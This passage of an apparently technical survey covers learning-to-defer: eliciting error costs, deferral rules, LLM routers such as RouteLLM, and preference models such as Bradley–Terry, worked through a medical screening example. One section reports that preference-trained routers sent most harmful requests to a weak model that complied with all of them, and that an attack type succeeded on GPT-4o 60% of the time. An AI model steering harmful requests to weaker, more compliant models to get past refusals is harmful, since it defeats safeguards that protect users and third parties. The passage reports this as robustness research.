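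Uncertainty about the cost ratio widens these bounds. If the programme knows only that a miss is as bad as 3 to 5 false alarms, the same two answers place the fee between 0.03 and 0.10. With the ratio fixed at 4, the remaining uncertainty about the fee has little effect on the deferral range. A fee of 0.04 gives a range of 0.038 to 0.66, and a fee of 0.08 gives 0.049 to 0.63.

The head might also refuse C because the radiologist has no time to read 1,600 scans, in which case her answer reflects a limit on capacity rather than a price. A programme with a fixed limit does not need to ask about the fee. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) proves that, when a system may consult an expert on at most a share β of cases, the best rule is to consult the expert on cases where doing so is expected to lower the loss by more than a cut-off τ. This τ is the smallest non-negative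 value that keeps consultations within the limit.

Before any fee, the radiologist lowers the expected cost by 0.085 for a patient at 0.05, by 0.64 at 0.2 and by 0.12 at 0.6. If her limited time sets the threshold at τ = 0.1, the programme should defer the second and third patients but not the first, just as it would with a fee of 0.1. The programme still needs the error costs, because they determine the ranking.

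The theorem assumes that these reductions vary continuously. If there are only finitely many kinds of patient, the limit may be reached partway through one kind. Charusaie and Samadi (2024), in *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems*, show that finding the best deterministic rule is then NP-hard, because the knapsack problem with indivisible items is a special case. Letting the rule choose at random for some patients removes the difficulty.

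Pugnana and colleagues also question whether an expert should take over the decision at all. In their example, the label has four possible values and depends on two yes-or-no features. The machine has access to one feature and the expert to the other, so each is right half the time, and no rule for choosing between them does better. A model that uses both its own feature and the one the expert reports is always right. A hospital could include this option in its comparisons by offering a system in which the radiologist reports a finding and the machine makes the decision.

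### From elicited costs to a deferral rule

Once the programme has estimates of the costs, the probabilities and the radiologist's error rates, it can calculate the expected cost of each action and choose the action with the lowest. A short derivation shows how much slightly wrong estimates can increase the expected cost.

Let c_a be the true expected cost of action a for one patient and ĉ_a its estimate, and suppose that no estimate is off by more than ε. Let â be the action with the lowest estimated cost and a* the action that is really the cheapest. Then

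c_â ≤ ĉ_â + ε ≤ ĉ_a* + ε ≤ c_a* + 2ε.

The outer steps use the error bound, and the middle step holds because â has the lowest estimated loss. The rule's loss therefore exceeds that of the best action by at most 2ε for any patient, and so also on average. The rule chooses the best action whenever that action's loss is more than 2ε below that of each of the other two.

Suppose the programme estimates a patient's probability at 0.04 when it is really 0.05. The estimated costs are 0.160 for "no" and 0.162 for deferring, so it sends the patient home. The true costs are 0.200 and 0.165. The largest error in any cost estimate is 0.04, so the loss can be at most 0.08, and here it is 0.035.

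The bound can also indicate when to stop asking questions. The earlier search over classifiers placed the head's cost ratio between 3.6 and 4.3, and her choices between systems placed the fee between 0.04 and 0.08. The programme could use a ratio of 3.9 and a fee of 0.06. If the probabilities and error rates are right, then for patients with a probability below 0.1, the estimated cost of "no" is off by at most 0.04 and the estimated cost of deferring by at most 0.024, so the programme loses at most 0.08 on any of these patients, less than a tenth of the cost of a false alarm.

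Charusaie and Samadi prove a more general guarantee for rules that must also satisfy constraints, such as a limit on deferrals or equal treatment of two groups. Their bound has a term for the accuracy of the estimated scores, which plays the same role as ε, and terms that shrink as the sample grows.

Alves and colleagues build their fraud detection system from separate estimates of this kind. One model estimates the probability of fraud, another estimates how likely each analyst is to be right on each case, and an assigner then distributes the cases. In tests with synthetic analysts, the system reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. They advise against training the classifier and the rejector together, because this makes the classifier worse on the cases likely to be deferred, which it may still have to decide when analysts are away. Separate estimates also let a programme that is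 still eliciting costs change the cost ratio in the final calculation without retraining the models of illness and of the radiologist's errors.

The alternative is to put the elicited costs into the standard deferral loss and train a rejector on a surrogate. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* describes a version that trains the classifier first, freezes it and treats it as one of the experts. A router is then trained to choose among the experts by minimising a weighted loss like Mozannar and Sontag's. The weight on expert k is 1 − c_k, where c_k is the cost of choosing that expert, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The paper suggests costs of the form α_k × (1 if expert k is wrong) + β_k, where β_k is a fee. For the screening programme, α has to be 4 for ill patients and 1 for healthy ones.

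After dividing by the largest possible cost, 4.05, the weights are 0.01 on the machine and 0.99 on the radiologist when the machine misses an ill patient and the radiologist does not. When the machine raises a false alarm and the radiologist does not, they are 0.75 and 0.99. The difference between the weights is about four times as large in the first case, so the elicited ratio makes a miss pull the router towards the radiologist about four times as strongly as a false alarm does.

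This training needs every patient's diagnosis, but the radiologist does not have to read every scan. The algorithm in the paper queries at most one expert per training case and concentrates on cases where the routers that still fit the data disagree. In experiments, it matched the accuracy of the usual method with less than 40% of the expert queries.

The consistency of a surrogate concerns only the costs that somebody entered. Let u be the trained rule's regret under the elicited costs, and suppose that these change the average cost of any rule by at most ε. The argument that gave 2ε then shows that the rule's regret under the true costs is at most

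u + 2ε.

Consistency makes u shrink towards zero but does not affect ε. A consistent method given equal error costs will converge on the range from 0.15 to 0.85 however much data it has.

### Training the rejector on preferred answers

A programme can also learn when to defer without using costs. It shows judges the machine's answer and the expert's answer to the same case, records which they prefer, and trains a model to predict that preference from the features of the case. It then defers when the judges are likely enough to prefer the expert's answer. It has to make this prediction before the expert answers, because the aim is to avoid consulting her unnecessarily.

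The best-known example routes questions between two language models. Ong, Almahairi and colleagues (2024), in *RouteLLM*, trained a router to choose between a strong, expensive model and a weak, cheap one. The router estimates the probability that the strong model's answer to a question q would win a comparison, and then applies a threshold α:

use the strong model if P(strong wins | q) ≥ α, and otherwise the weak one.

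Raising α saves money and lowers quality.

The training data came from Chatbot Arena, a website where users ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer or declare a tie. After removing very short prompts, Ong and colleagues had about 65,000 votes on 64 models. Each pair of models had too few votes, so they grouped the models into ten tiers by their position on the site's leaderboard. They treated the top two tiers as strong and the third as weak.

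RouteLLM tests four ways of predicting the winner. The first fits a Bradley–Terry model for each new question, giving more weight to votes on similar questions. The second, matrix factorisation, learns a score for each model on each question and applies a logistic function to the difference between two scores. The other two fine-tune language models, the small BERT and the larger Llama 3 8B.

In the main test, GPT-4 was the strong model and Mixtral 8x7B the weak one. Both have long been superseded, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. The table shows what share of questions the matrix factorisation router had to send to GPT-4 to close half the gap in quality between the two models:

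| Test | Random routing | Trained on Arena votes | With added labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT Bench, open-ended questions | 49% | 25% | 13% |
| MMLU, multiple choice | 50% | 45% | 35% |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 50% | 54% | 39% |

Human votes alone helped a lot on open-ended questions, slightly on multiple choice and not at all on mathematics. Ong and colleagues attribute the difference to how closely each test resembled the questions in the voting data. For MMLU, they added about 1,500 questions with known answers, less than 2% of the training data. For the other two tests, they added about 120,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4, which cost around $700 in total. The best result on MT Bench therefore depended heavily on a model's preferences, and a language model also graded the answers on that test.

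Ong and colleagues report that the best routers cut costs by a factor of up to 3.66, compared with a router that chooses at random, while keeping 95% of GPT-4's quality. To reach that quality, the random router sends 49% of questions to GPT-4 and the trained router sends 13%. The 95% is less impressive than it sounds. It corresponds to a score of 8.8 against GPT-4's 9.3, which closes half the gap between Mixtral and GPT-4, so Mixtral alone must have scored about 8.3, or 89% of GPT-4's score.

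The routers transferred, without retraining, to models that did not appear in the training data. On MT Bench, they beat random routing between two Claude 3 models and between two Llama 3.1 models. This suggests that they had learned something about which questions are hard for weaker models in general.

### Routers on easy questions

A year later, Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2025), in *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, tested what that something was. They collected easy questions, defined as ones that the weak model answers as well as the strong one, so that a good router would send them to the weak model. They tested three of the RouteLLM routers with GPT-4o as the strong model and small open models as the weak ones. They also tested two commercial routers on Amazon's Bedrock service, each of which chooses between models of a single company. The table shows the percentage of questions that went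 to the strong model:

| Questions | Matrix factorisation | BERT | Llama 3 | Random | Bedrock, Meta models | Bedrock, Anthropic models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple programming | 100 | 100 | 92 | 57 | 32 | 30 |
| Easy LeetCode problems | 99.8 | 100 | 100 | 51 | 24 | 7 |
| One-step arithmetic | 100 | 98 | 100 | 50 | 70 | 64 |
| Harmful requests | 4 | 8 | 48 | 50 | 69 | 10 |

The preference-trained routers sent almost every programming and arithmetic question to the expensive model. Kassem and colleagues conclude that these routers respond to a question's category rather than its difficulty. Such a rule can do well on average if strong models usually win on code, but it wastes money on easy programming questions. The commercial routers were more economical on code but still sent most arithmetic questions to the stronger model. Because the routers choose between different models,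 their figures are not a direct comparison of routing methods.

The bottom row is more worrying because two of the preference-trained routers sent more than 90% of harmful requests to the weak model, Mistral-7B. In these tests, Mistral-7B complied with all of them, while GPT-4o refused both the plain requests and those disguised by one type of attack. Another type of attack succeeded on GPT-4o 60% of the time. A routing mistake on a harmful request can do far more damage than one on homework, but the votes contain no information about this difference for the router to learn from.

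In the screening programme also, if the radiologist is usually better on scans of dense tissue, a router trained on preferred answers might send her all of them, including those the machine reads well. The programme can check for this by counting how many cases the router defers among those that both the radiologist and the machine got right.

### Why a win rate cannot be weighed against a fee

A win rate measures how often the expert's answer is better. Whether she is worth her fee also depends on how much better it is. Suppose there are two groups of patients, and whenever the machine and the radiologist disagree, she is right:

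| Group | Her answer is better | What a better answer avoids | Average saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | for 10% of patients | a false alarm, cost 1 | 0.10 |
| 2 | for 5% of patients | a miss, cost 4 | 0.20 |

When the fee rises to 0.15 in a busy month, the programme should now defer group 2 but not group 1. No threshold on the win rate does this. A threshold below 5% defers both groups, one above 10% defers neither, and one in between defers only group 1. Limiting the number of deferrals would not help either, because the win rate ranks group 1 ahead of group 2.

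Kassem and colleagues define the aim of routing as maximising λ × quality − cost, where λ converts quality into money. Votes contain no information about λ. At the prices Ong and colleagues give, a 500-token answer from GPT-4 cost about 1.2 cents more than one from Mixtral. Whether a 60% chance of a better answer is worth 1.2 cents depends on what the user needs the answer for. Ong and colleagues let the user choose α, for example to spend a given budget, but this determines only how many questions go to the strong model.

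The Bradley–Terry model converts a win rate into a difference in utility, but it measures that difference in units of the noise in the judge's answers. Without an estimate of how consistently the judge answers, the programme cannot determine whether the difference exceeds a deferral penalty measured in false alarms.

There are two simple remedies. If every better answer is worth the same amount v, the programme should defer when

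P(expert better) − P(machine better) > fee / v,

so it only has to elicit v. In the screening example v varies, and it would have to estimate the rates separately for misses and false alarms.

The programme can also include the fee in the question. For each patient, the head then chooses between the machine's answer now and the radiologist's answer for the price of one consultation. If she understands the costs and chooses before anyone knows the diagnosis, she prefers the radiologist when the expected saving exceeds the fee. A 50% win rate then marks the boundary for deferring for any judge whose noise is symmetric, whatever its scale. As with other choices between actions, her misjudgements of risk will affect the result, and a majority vote can hide a few patients with much more at stake.

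### Choosing a team from comparisons

A hospital with many radiologists or several diagnostic models may first want to choose which ones to keep available. *Efficient Ensemble Selection from Binary and Pairwise Feedback* (Neoh, Teh and colleagues, 2026) studies how to choose a committee of k experts from a larger pool by trying them on sample tasks. A committee's value on a task is the value of its best member on that task.

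In the version with right and wrong answers, the gain from adding a candidate is

(share of tasks on which the committee fails) × (share of those that the candidate solves).

Suppose the first radiologist is right on 80% of scans. Adding a second who is right on 75% overall, but on only 10% of the scans the first gets wrong, raises coverage, the share of scans that at least one of them gets right, by 2 percentage points. Adding instead someone who is right on only 40% overall, but on 60% of the first one's failures, raises it by 12 points. Neoh and colleagues therefore test new candidates only on tasks that the current committee fails. This can save many queries, and it keeps the standard guarantee for greedy selection that the committee's coverage is at least 63% of the best committee's, apart from a small error.

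With pairwise feedback, each query reveals which of two experts did better on a task. The aim is to choose a committee whose best member beats every outside expert on the largest possible share of tasks. Greedily adding one expert at a time no longer has the same guarantee, because an expert can add more to a large committee than to a small one. Neoh and colleagues optimise a related objective for which the greedy method works and then convert the result. Their pairwise experiments used preferences derived from scores for language models, with no human judges.

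The result is a fixed team, and the hospital still needs a rejector to decide who reads each scan. The theory assumes that the team's best answer is the one used, but a patient whose scan goes to the wrong member doesn't benefit from the better answer another member would have given. The comparisons also don't weight errors by severity, so preventing a miss counts as much as preventing a false alarm.

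### Learning from analysts' corrections

Comparisons with the machine also arise in ordinary work, whenever an expert confirms or corrects its answer. Jalalvand, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive alert prioritisation in security operations centres via learning to defer*, use such corrections to train a rejector while the system is running. A security operations centre may receive more than 10,000 alerts a day. In their system, a model assigns each alert one of five priorities, from normal to critical. A second program, trained by reinforcement learning, either accepts the priority or defers the alert to an analyst. The analyst's verdict determines the reward:

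| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| Deferred, analyst changes the priority to critical | 9 |
| Deferred, analyst changes it to high | 7 |
| Deferred, analyst changes it to medium | 5 |
| Deferred, analyst changes it to low | 3 |
| Deferred, analyst changes it to normal | 1 |
| Deferred, analyst confirms the priority | −5 |
| Not deferred | 0 |

These rewards determine how much each type of error counts and the penalty for deferring unnecessarily. For a single alert considered on its own, suppose the analyst will change the priority to critical with probability p and otherwise confirm it. Deferring is worthwhile when 9p > 5(1 − p), or p > 0.36. If the possible correction is to normal, deferring is worthwhile only when p > 0.83. Jalalvand and colleagues chose the numbers themselves and note that they can be changed. An analyst who would rather check 100 alerts unnecessarily than overlook one critical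 attack needs a reward of 500 instead of 9, which would lower the first threshold to about 0.01.

The system learns from the corrections where the model is wrong, but not how much a mistake matters. In this respect, the corrections are more like diagnoses than comparisons of utilities. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, a 2026 survey, describes the method as learning its rewards from analysts' preferences, but the original paper uses a fixed reward formula. A centre could set the values in that formula by asking its analysts how many unnecessary checks they would accept to catch one critical alert.

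On two standard datasets of network attacks, the system classified critical alerts more accurately than the baselines, by 13–16% on the first and 60–67% on the second. It also deferred 37% fewer alerts on the first. The datasets' correct labels stood in for the analysts' verdicts, so the tests give little evidence of how the system would work with analysts who make mistakes or get tired. The rewards also don't account for the analyst's errors, because her verdict counts as the truth.

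The system also learns nothing about an alert it does not defer, so it has to defer some at random, especially early on. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) treats a related problem in which experts come and go and their reliability changes. Its algorithm learns only whether the action it took was correct. That feedback is not a preference either, and a correct answer counts the same whether it prevented a miss or a false alarm.

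### What a joint guarantee would need

None of these papers proves a guarantee for training a classifier and a rejector together from pairwise preferences. The deferral theorems of Pugnana and colleagues, Charusaie and Samadi, and *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* assume that true labels are available. Ong and colleagues learn from preferences, but they choose between models that are already trained and prove nothing about the result.

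No single kind of comparison determines everything a deferral rule depends on, so a theorem would have to specify a sufficient mix of comparisons, probably together with some diagnoses.

Training would also need a surrogate loss that works for preferences. *Mind the Gap* (Mohri and Zhong, 2026) proves that the usual surrogates give no meaningful guarantee for typical neural networks. For example, people may always prefer the first of two options that are so similar that no model in the class can score them more than 0.01 apart. A model that ranks them correctly then has a logistic loss of at least 0.688. A model that gives every option the same score has a loss of 0.693 but may rank the pair wrongly every time. The surrogate loss can therefore be almost at its minimum while the ranking error is as large as possible.

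Mohri and Zhong restore a guarantee by using a loss that enforces a minimum gap between the two scores. This approach does not carry over directly to deferral. At a probability of 0.04, sending a patient home and deferring are equally good, so the scores should have no gap. Choosing wrongly for patients near that probability also does little harm. A theorem for deferral should therefore bound the harm from wrong choices rather than the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order.

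The 2ε argument suggests how to do this. The average regret across patients is at most twice the average of each patient's largest error among the three estimated costs. Guarantees for preference learning usually limit the error on the pairs that people compared. To connect the two, we still need a condition under which those pairs cover the choices that the finished rule will have to make, including the choice between the machine and the expert.

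Joint training makes this harder because the classifier keeps changing. Suppose the classifier and the radiologist both answered "no" for a patient, so nobody had to compare their answers. If the classifier outputs "yes" after further training, nobody has judged which answer is right. A method that learns from preferred answers would have to collect new comparisons during training or infer them from a model of the costs and the diagnosis. Training the classifier first and freezing it avoids the problem, but the classifier then cannot specialise in the patients who are not deferred to the radiologist.

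## Checking the learned rule and finding its faults

No theorem covers every step from comparisons to a deferral rule, so a hospital has to test the finished rule. The five checks below start with the answers and end with the decisions, because a later check means little if an earlier one has failed. The stopping points come from the numbers in the screening example and are not an established standard.

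### Five checks before deployment

The first check is to ask some questions twice, a few weeks apart and with the two options in swapped positions. If the head of the programme prefers an option with probability p, her two answers agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². With costs of 4 and 1, the Bradley–Terry model gives p = 0.953 for "a miss is worse than a false alarm", so 91% of repeats should agree. Among 40 repeated questions of this difficulty, three or four contradictions are normal, while eight or more would occur only about 2.5% of the time. If there are eight, the programme should stop, because her answers are noisier than the model assumes or depend on which option comes first. If a share a of the repeats agree, no model can predict more than (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2 of her answers on average, so with 68% agreement the limit is 80%.

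The next check is for cycles, in which she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Noise alone produces some. If neighbouring options are one unit of utility apart, the Bradley–Terry model predicts a cycle in 13% of triples, compared with 25% for someone who guesses. The direction of the cycles is more informative than their number. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that the model can represent a set of preferences only if the odds of preferring A to B equal h(A) / h(B) for some positive score h. The three odds around a triple then multiply to 1, so cycles in the two directions must be equally common.

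Suppose the head picks the classifier with fewer false alarms when two classifiers differ by fewer than 15 misses. Otherwise, she picks the one with fewer misses. In the example population, thresholds of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 miss 10, 23 and 30 cases, so she prefers 0.2 to 0.1 and 0.3 to 0.2, but also 0.1 to 0.3. The later rounds of the search over classifiers compare only close neighbours, so they never reveal this cycle. If eight triples produce cycles, the chance under the Bradley–Terry model that all eight run in this direction is 1 in 256. If all eight do, the programme should stop, because no cost ratio describes her choices.

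The third check is to hold back some answers and see whether the fitted rule predicts them, but this is only useful with the right questions. Suppose the head's threshold is 0.2 but the learned rule uses 0.5, which treats both errors as equally bad. Only 105 of the 10,000 people in the example have a probability between the two, so the rule matches her decisions for 98.95% of patients. A test on 200 random patients would find no disagreement 12% of the time, and even a rule that flags nobody would match her on 96%. Yet the learned rule sends home more than a quarter of the 400 people she would flag, and it raises the total cost from 215 to 295 false alarms. Random pairs of error tables, like those in the trial with ten participants, have the same weakness.

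The held-out questions should therefore be ones on which rival cost ratios predict opposite answers. For example, asking whether 10 misses are worse than 30 false alarms tests a ratio of 4 against a ratio of 2. If the fitted ratio predicts fewer than 26 of 40 such answers correctly, chance could explain the result and the rule isn't ready.

The fourth check compares the implied threshold with decisions that the expert endorses. The earlier search put the head's ratio between 3.6 and 4.3 and her threshold between 0.19 and 0.22. The programme can show her 100 similar patients, tell her that 30 of them are ill, and ask whether to flag them all. Stating the number prevents a misjudgement of risk from affecting her answer. Some of the proposals should be the opposite of what the rule recommends, since people may approve whatever a system suggests. If she would send these patients home, she considers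 30 misses less harmful than 70 false alarms, so her ratio is below 2.3. If the range implied by her answers doesn't overlap with the one from the earlier search, the programme should stop deployment until it knows which of the two describes her.

Finally, vary the cost ratio over its remaining uncertainty and count the decisions that change. Between 3.6 and 4.3, only about 15 of 10,000 do. If the answers had only placed the ratio between 2.3 and 9, the threshold could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.3, and 120 decisions would depend on it. The table shows the total cost of four thresholds, measured in false alarms, if 0.5 is the hospital's current practice:

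| True cost ratio | Threshold 0.1 | Threshold 0.2 | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 (current) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 223 | 177 | 170 | 195 |
| 4 | 240 | 215 | 220 | 295 |
| 9 | 290 | 330 | 370 | 595 |

A threshold of 0.2 beats current practice at every plausible ratio, so the programme can use it despite the 120 uncertain decisions, perhaps with a radiologist reading those scans. A threshold of 0.1 is worse than current practice if the ratio is 2.3. The programme should not deploy a rule that is worse than current practice at any plausible ratio. If the system defers, the programme should also check the rule across plausible values of the fee and the radiologist's error rates.

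### When the noise model is wrong

Pukdee and colleagues ask what a Bradley–Terry fit recovers when people's answers do not follow the model. Every pair of options has a true share, meaning the proportion of answers that would favour the first option in the long run. They prove that fitting the model by maximum likelihood amounts, with unlimited data, to minimising

average over compared pairs of KL(true share ‖ fitted share),

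where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much worse the fitted share predicts answers than the true share does. If the model is right, the best fit reproduces the true share for every pair in the data. If it is wrong, the best fit is a compromise, and the pairs that appear most often have the most influence on it.

This can distort a cost ratio. Take the earlier expert whose costs are 4 and 1, but whose answers are twice as noisy when she compares a miss with a false alarm. Asking her three questions equally often gives the following fit:

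| Question | True share | Fitted share |
|---|---|---|
| Is a false alarm worse than no error? | 73.1% | 76.4% |
| Is a miss worse than a false alarm? | 81.8% | 85.1% |
| Is a miss worse than no error? | 98.2% | 94.9% |

The fitted cost ratio is 2.5. If the programme drops the second question, the ratio becomes 4, and if it drops the third instead, the ratio stays at 2.5. The model fits the remaining two questions perfectly either way, so the fault shows only when all three are included. A standard test of fit would detect the fault about half the time with 100 answers per question and about 95% of the time with 300.

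Pukdee and colleagues illustrated the theorem with artificial preferences that no Bradley–Terry model can represent. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the fitted utilities approached those of the closest Bradley–Terry model, much as they did when the model was correct. But the average error in the predicted shares was still 6.6 percentage points, compared with 2.8 when the model was correct.

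The model holds if the preferred and rejected options vary independently of each other within each context. If they don't, for instance because someone created the preferred option by editing the rejected one, the model becomes doubtful, though the preferences may still fit it.

Data can also be too poor for a model that is right. The margin of a pair is the difference between its two utilities, and the fitted order is correct whenever the error in that difference is smaller than the margin. Connectivity describes how well the comparisons cover the options that matter later. It is the smallest value, over all candidate utility functions f and g, of

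The ratio is the average squared difference between the margins under f and under g on compared pairs, divided by the variance of f − g over the options of interest.

If a programme compares blood-test patients only with each other and surgical patients only with each other, connectivity is zero, because raising every utility in one group changes no answer. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, with high probability and for any k > 0,

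share of pairs in the right order ≥ share of pairs with a margin of at least k − D × C / (k² × connectivity),

where D is a constant and C usually shrinks like 1/√n for n comparisons. Guaranteeing the order of pairs with half the margin then takes 16 times as many comparisons. The two actions have nearly equal utilities close to the decision threshold, so the guarantee is weakest there.

In simulations with 16 items, making the rejected options either very easy or very hard to beat lowered connectivity. Low connectivity consistently came with poor accuracy, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy. Pukdee and colleagues also trained models on four public collections of preferences between written replies and tested them all on one of them, UltraFeedback. Training on SHP, which had the smallest margins but the highest connectivity, gave 78.4% accuracy, compared with 74.0% for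 HH-RLHF, which had larger margins but less than a quarter of SHP's connectivity. Training on UltraFeedback itself gave the largest margins and the highest accuracy, 82.2%. Four collections provide little evidence, and another model had labelled the test pairs.

The simplest remedy is to ask fewer but more informative questions. Thousands of easy pairs pull the fit towards matching easy answers, so the programme can leave them out and ask whether one miss is worse than k false alarms, for values of k near the suspected ratio. It then only has to find the k at which the head's preference reverses. That k is 4 even if these answers are twice as noisy as the model assumes. Each answer is less certain, however: at k = 3 she would call the miss worse 62% of the time, and the majority of about 40 answers would be right 95% of the time. The programme should also keep some comparisons between different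 kinds of patient so that the comparisons stay connected.

Occasional carelessness needs a different remedy. If an expert guesses on 10% of questions, she gives the wrong answer to 5% even when the right one is obvious. An ordinary Bradley–Terry fit to such a question can never find a utility difference above log(0.95 / 0.05), or 2.9, however large the real difference is. Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, add a quality q to the model for each rater:

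P(rater prefers A to B) = q × (Bradley–Terry probability) + (1 − q) / 2.

The fitting algorithm never lowers the quantity it maximises, but it may stop at a local maximum. Estimating q requires enough answers from each expert. The method also assumes that all experts have the same utilities, so it may treat a careful doctor with unusual values as partly careless.

### When experts differ

Suppose half of the doctors assign a loss of 1 to each error, while the other half assign 9 to a miss and 1 to a false alarm. The average losses are then 5 for a miss and 1 for a false alarm, so the threshold that maximizes average utility is 0.17. But a single Bradley–Terry model fitted to all the doctors' answers can give a miss-to-false-alarm loss ratio of about 2.5 and a threshold of 0.28.

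Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, explain why. They study linear utilities with weights β that vary from person to person. If the differences in features between the compared options follow a normal distribution with mean zero, the pooled fit is proportional to

average over people of w(β) × β, where w(β) = average of p(1 − p) over the questions

and p is that person's probability of preferring the first option. The factor p(1 − p) is largest for someone who answers at random and close to zero for someone who never wavers, so the fit discounts the people with the strongest preferences. In the example, if the questions vary both kinds of error independently with a standard deviation of 1, each doctor in the first group counts about four times as much as one in the second.

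The average is questionable because the scale of a doctor's utilities reflects how consistently she chooses. A doctor who rarely wavers counts for more in the average, even if she cares no more than her colleagues. The example avoids this problem because both groups assign the same disutility to a false alarm.

The sign estimator finds the utility function that agrees with the most answers, ignoring how lopsided the answers are. Aouad and colleagues assume that each deviation from the average utility is as common as its opposite. If two options have the same average utility, the deviations cancel and the answers split evenly. Raising one option's average utility raises its share of the answers, so the majority always prefers the option with the higher average utility. With unlimited data, the estimator therefore orders the compared options correctly. For linear utilities, it also recovers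 the ratios of the average weights if the questions include small differences in every direction, and a decision threshold requires only such a ratio. The doctors in the example deviate from the average cost of a miss by 4 in either direction, so the assumption holds and the estimator would find the ratio of 5.

Without symmetry, the guarantee fails. Suppose 70% of the doctors belong to the first group and 30% to the second, and they are asked whether to accept two extra false alarms to avoid one miss. The first group loses 1 unit of utility by accepting and the second gains 7, so accepting is better by 1.4 units on average, but only 48.8% of answers favour it. As in the example of action A for 60% of patients and B for 40%, a majority can outvote a minority with much more at stake. Aouad and colleagues cite a proof that no method can recover average utility from such data in general.

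The estimator also needs more data and computation. Its error shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−1/3), where n is the number of answers, so halving the error takes eight times as many answers, compared with four times for a correctly specified Bradley–Terry fit. Because the loss counts agreements, it is a step function, and finding its exact minimum is NP-hard in general. Aouad and colleagues replace the steps with a smooth curve that they make steeper during training, whereas the usual logistic surrogate would bring the bias back.

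One test of the method used 200 simulated people, whose preferences between chatbot answers came from a language model prompted with real survey responses. The angle between the estimated and true average weights fell from 63° to 41°, and disagreement with the average preference fell from about 12% to 8%. This improvement is encouraging because the preferences did not satisfy the symmetry assumption, but 41° is still a large error, and no real people took part.

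A programme can tell whether experts differ by comparing how often doctors agree with themselves and with each other. If a doctor's repeated answers agree 91% of the time but two doctors agree on only 70% of clear questions, noise isn't the main cause of the disagreement. The programme can then fit a separate model for each doctor. This is practical when each model learns only a cost ratio, since ten doctors answering 20 questions each give 200 answers in total. When each model has many weights, splitting the same number of answers among ten doctors makes its typical error about three times as large as that of a single model fitted to all the answers.

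Grouping the doctors is a compromise, and its results are sensitive to the number of groups. In the simulations of Aouad and colleagues, two groups gave better results than a single pooled fit, three or five did worse than two, and the sign estimator outperformed all of them. Separate models also let the hospital see the disagreement and decide how to resolve it, while a pooled model hides the disagreement.

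### When people take shortcuts

Experts may also simplify a question before answering it. Suppose a doctor adds 5 units to the cost of a false alarm if it leads to any hospital stay, whether for one day or ten. A linear model fitted to patients who would stay zero or ten days adds half a unit per day. For a one-day stay, this makes the cost of a false alarm 1.5 instead of 6 and the threshold 0.27 instead of 0.6, so the model would flag a patient with a probability of 0.4 whom the doctor would send home.

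Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, develop models that can represent such rules. They start from axioms about choices:

- The order in which someone presents the options makes no difference.
- The probabilities for A against B and for B against C determine the probability for A against C.
- The effect of changing two features follows from the effects of changing each one alone.

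With some technical conditions, they prove that the probability of preferring A to B must have the form

σ(Σ_i [h_i(A_i) − h_i(B_i)]),

where A_i is the value of feature i for option A, σ is an S-shaped curve and each h_i is a function of a single feature. The person first transforms every feature, for instance by ignoring it or asking only whether it is above zero, and then adds up the results. Logistic regression is the special case in which σ is the logistic curve and every h_i is a straight line. A weaker version of the third axiom lets one feature change how the person treats another.

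Cousins and colleagues fitted a separate model to each of 55 people who had chosen which of two patients should receive a kidney. The models predicted 90% of held-out choices in both a 15-person and a 40-person study, compared with 90% and 89% for logistic regression. The new models are hardly better at prediction, but researchers can use them to infer how a person may decide. In one participant's model, whether a patient had any dependents mattered much more than how many, and the years of life gained mattered only for patients without dependents. Logistic regression predicted this person's choices almost as well (76% against 78%) but did not reveal either pattern. Researchers still need to test whether people would recognise themselves in these descriptions.

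A shortcut of this kind produces clustered errors, such as wrong predictions for nearly all one-day stays. Fitting a curve for each feature fixes this but takes more answers, especially if features interact. Cousins and colleagues allowed at most one feature to influence the others. Their model can't represent the head who ignores differences of fewer than 15 misses, because her cycles violate the second axiom. It is better to ask her about differences too large to ignore, although this makes the ratio less precise.

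A programme shouldn't copy every shortcut it finds. Cousins and colleagues note that some shortcuts come from fatigue or the wording of a question, and suggest replacing them with a rule the person chooses deliberately. The doctor above should therefore be told that she treated one day like ten, and asked whether she meant to.

### When people judge a decision by its result

Suppose a patient has a 0.1 probability of being ill. Sending the patient home has an expected loss of 0.4 and flagging has an expected loss of 0.9, so sending the patient home is right. If the patient turns out to be ill, a reviewer may still call the decision wrong. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) compares these two ways of judging for sequences of actions. The usual model assumes that people prefer the sequence that collected more reward. The paper's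 alternative assumes that people prefer the sequence with less regret, meaning the expected reward lost by not choosing the best action at each step. In the screening example, flagging has a regret of 0.5 and sending the patient home has none, whatever the diagnosis.

Knox and colleagues give an example in which preferences based on results leave out needed information. A safe action always yields 0, while a risky one is equally likely to yield a gain g or a loss of 10, so the risk is worth taking only if g is above 10. A perfectly consistent person who judges by results prefers the gain to the safe action and the safe action to the loss, whether g is 9 or 11, so one cannot tell from these preferences whether the risk is worth taking. A person who judges decisions prefers the risky action when g is 11, even when it led to the loss. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons by someone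 who judges decisions always determine which decisions are best, if the comparisons cover every pair of sequences.

To see how people judge, one study collected 1,812 preferences from 50 online workers, who watched short clips of a delivery van on a grid. On held-out answers, the regret model had a loss of 0.57, the usual model 0.62, and guessing 0.69. These losses correspond to giving the person's actual answer a typical probability of 57%, 54% and 50%, respectively. With small sets of answers, the regret model also led to near-optimal driving more often than the usual model did.

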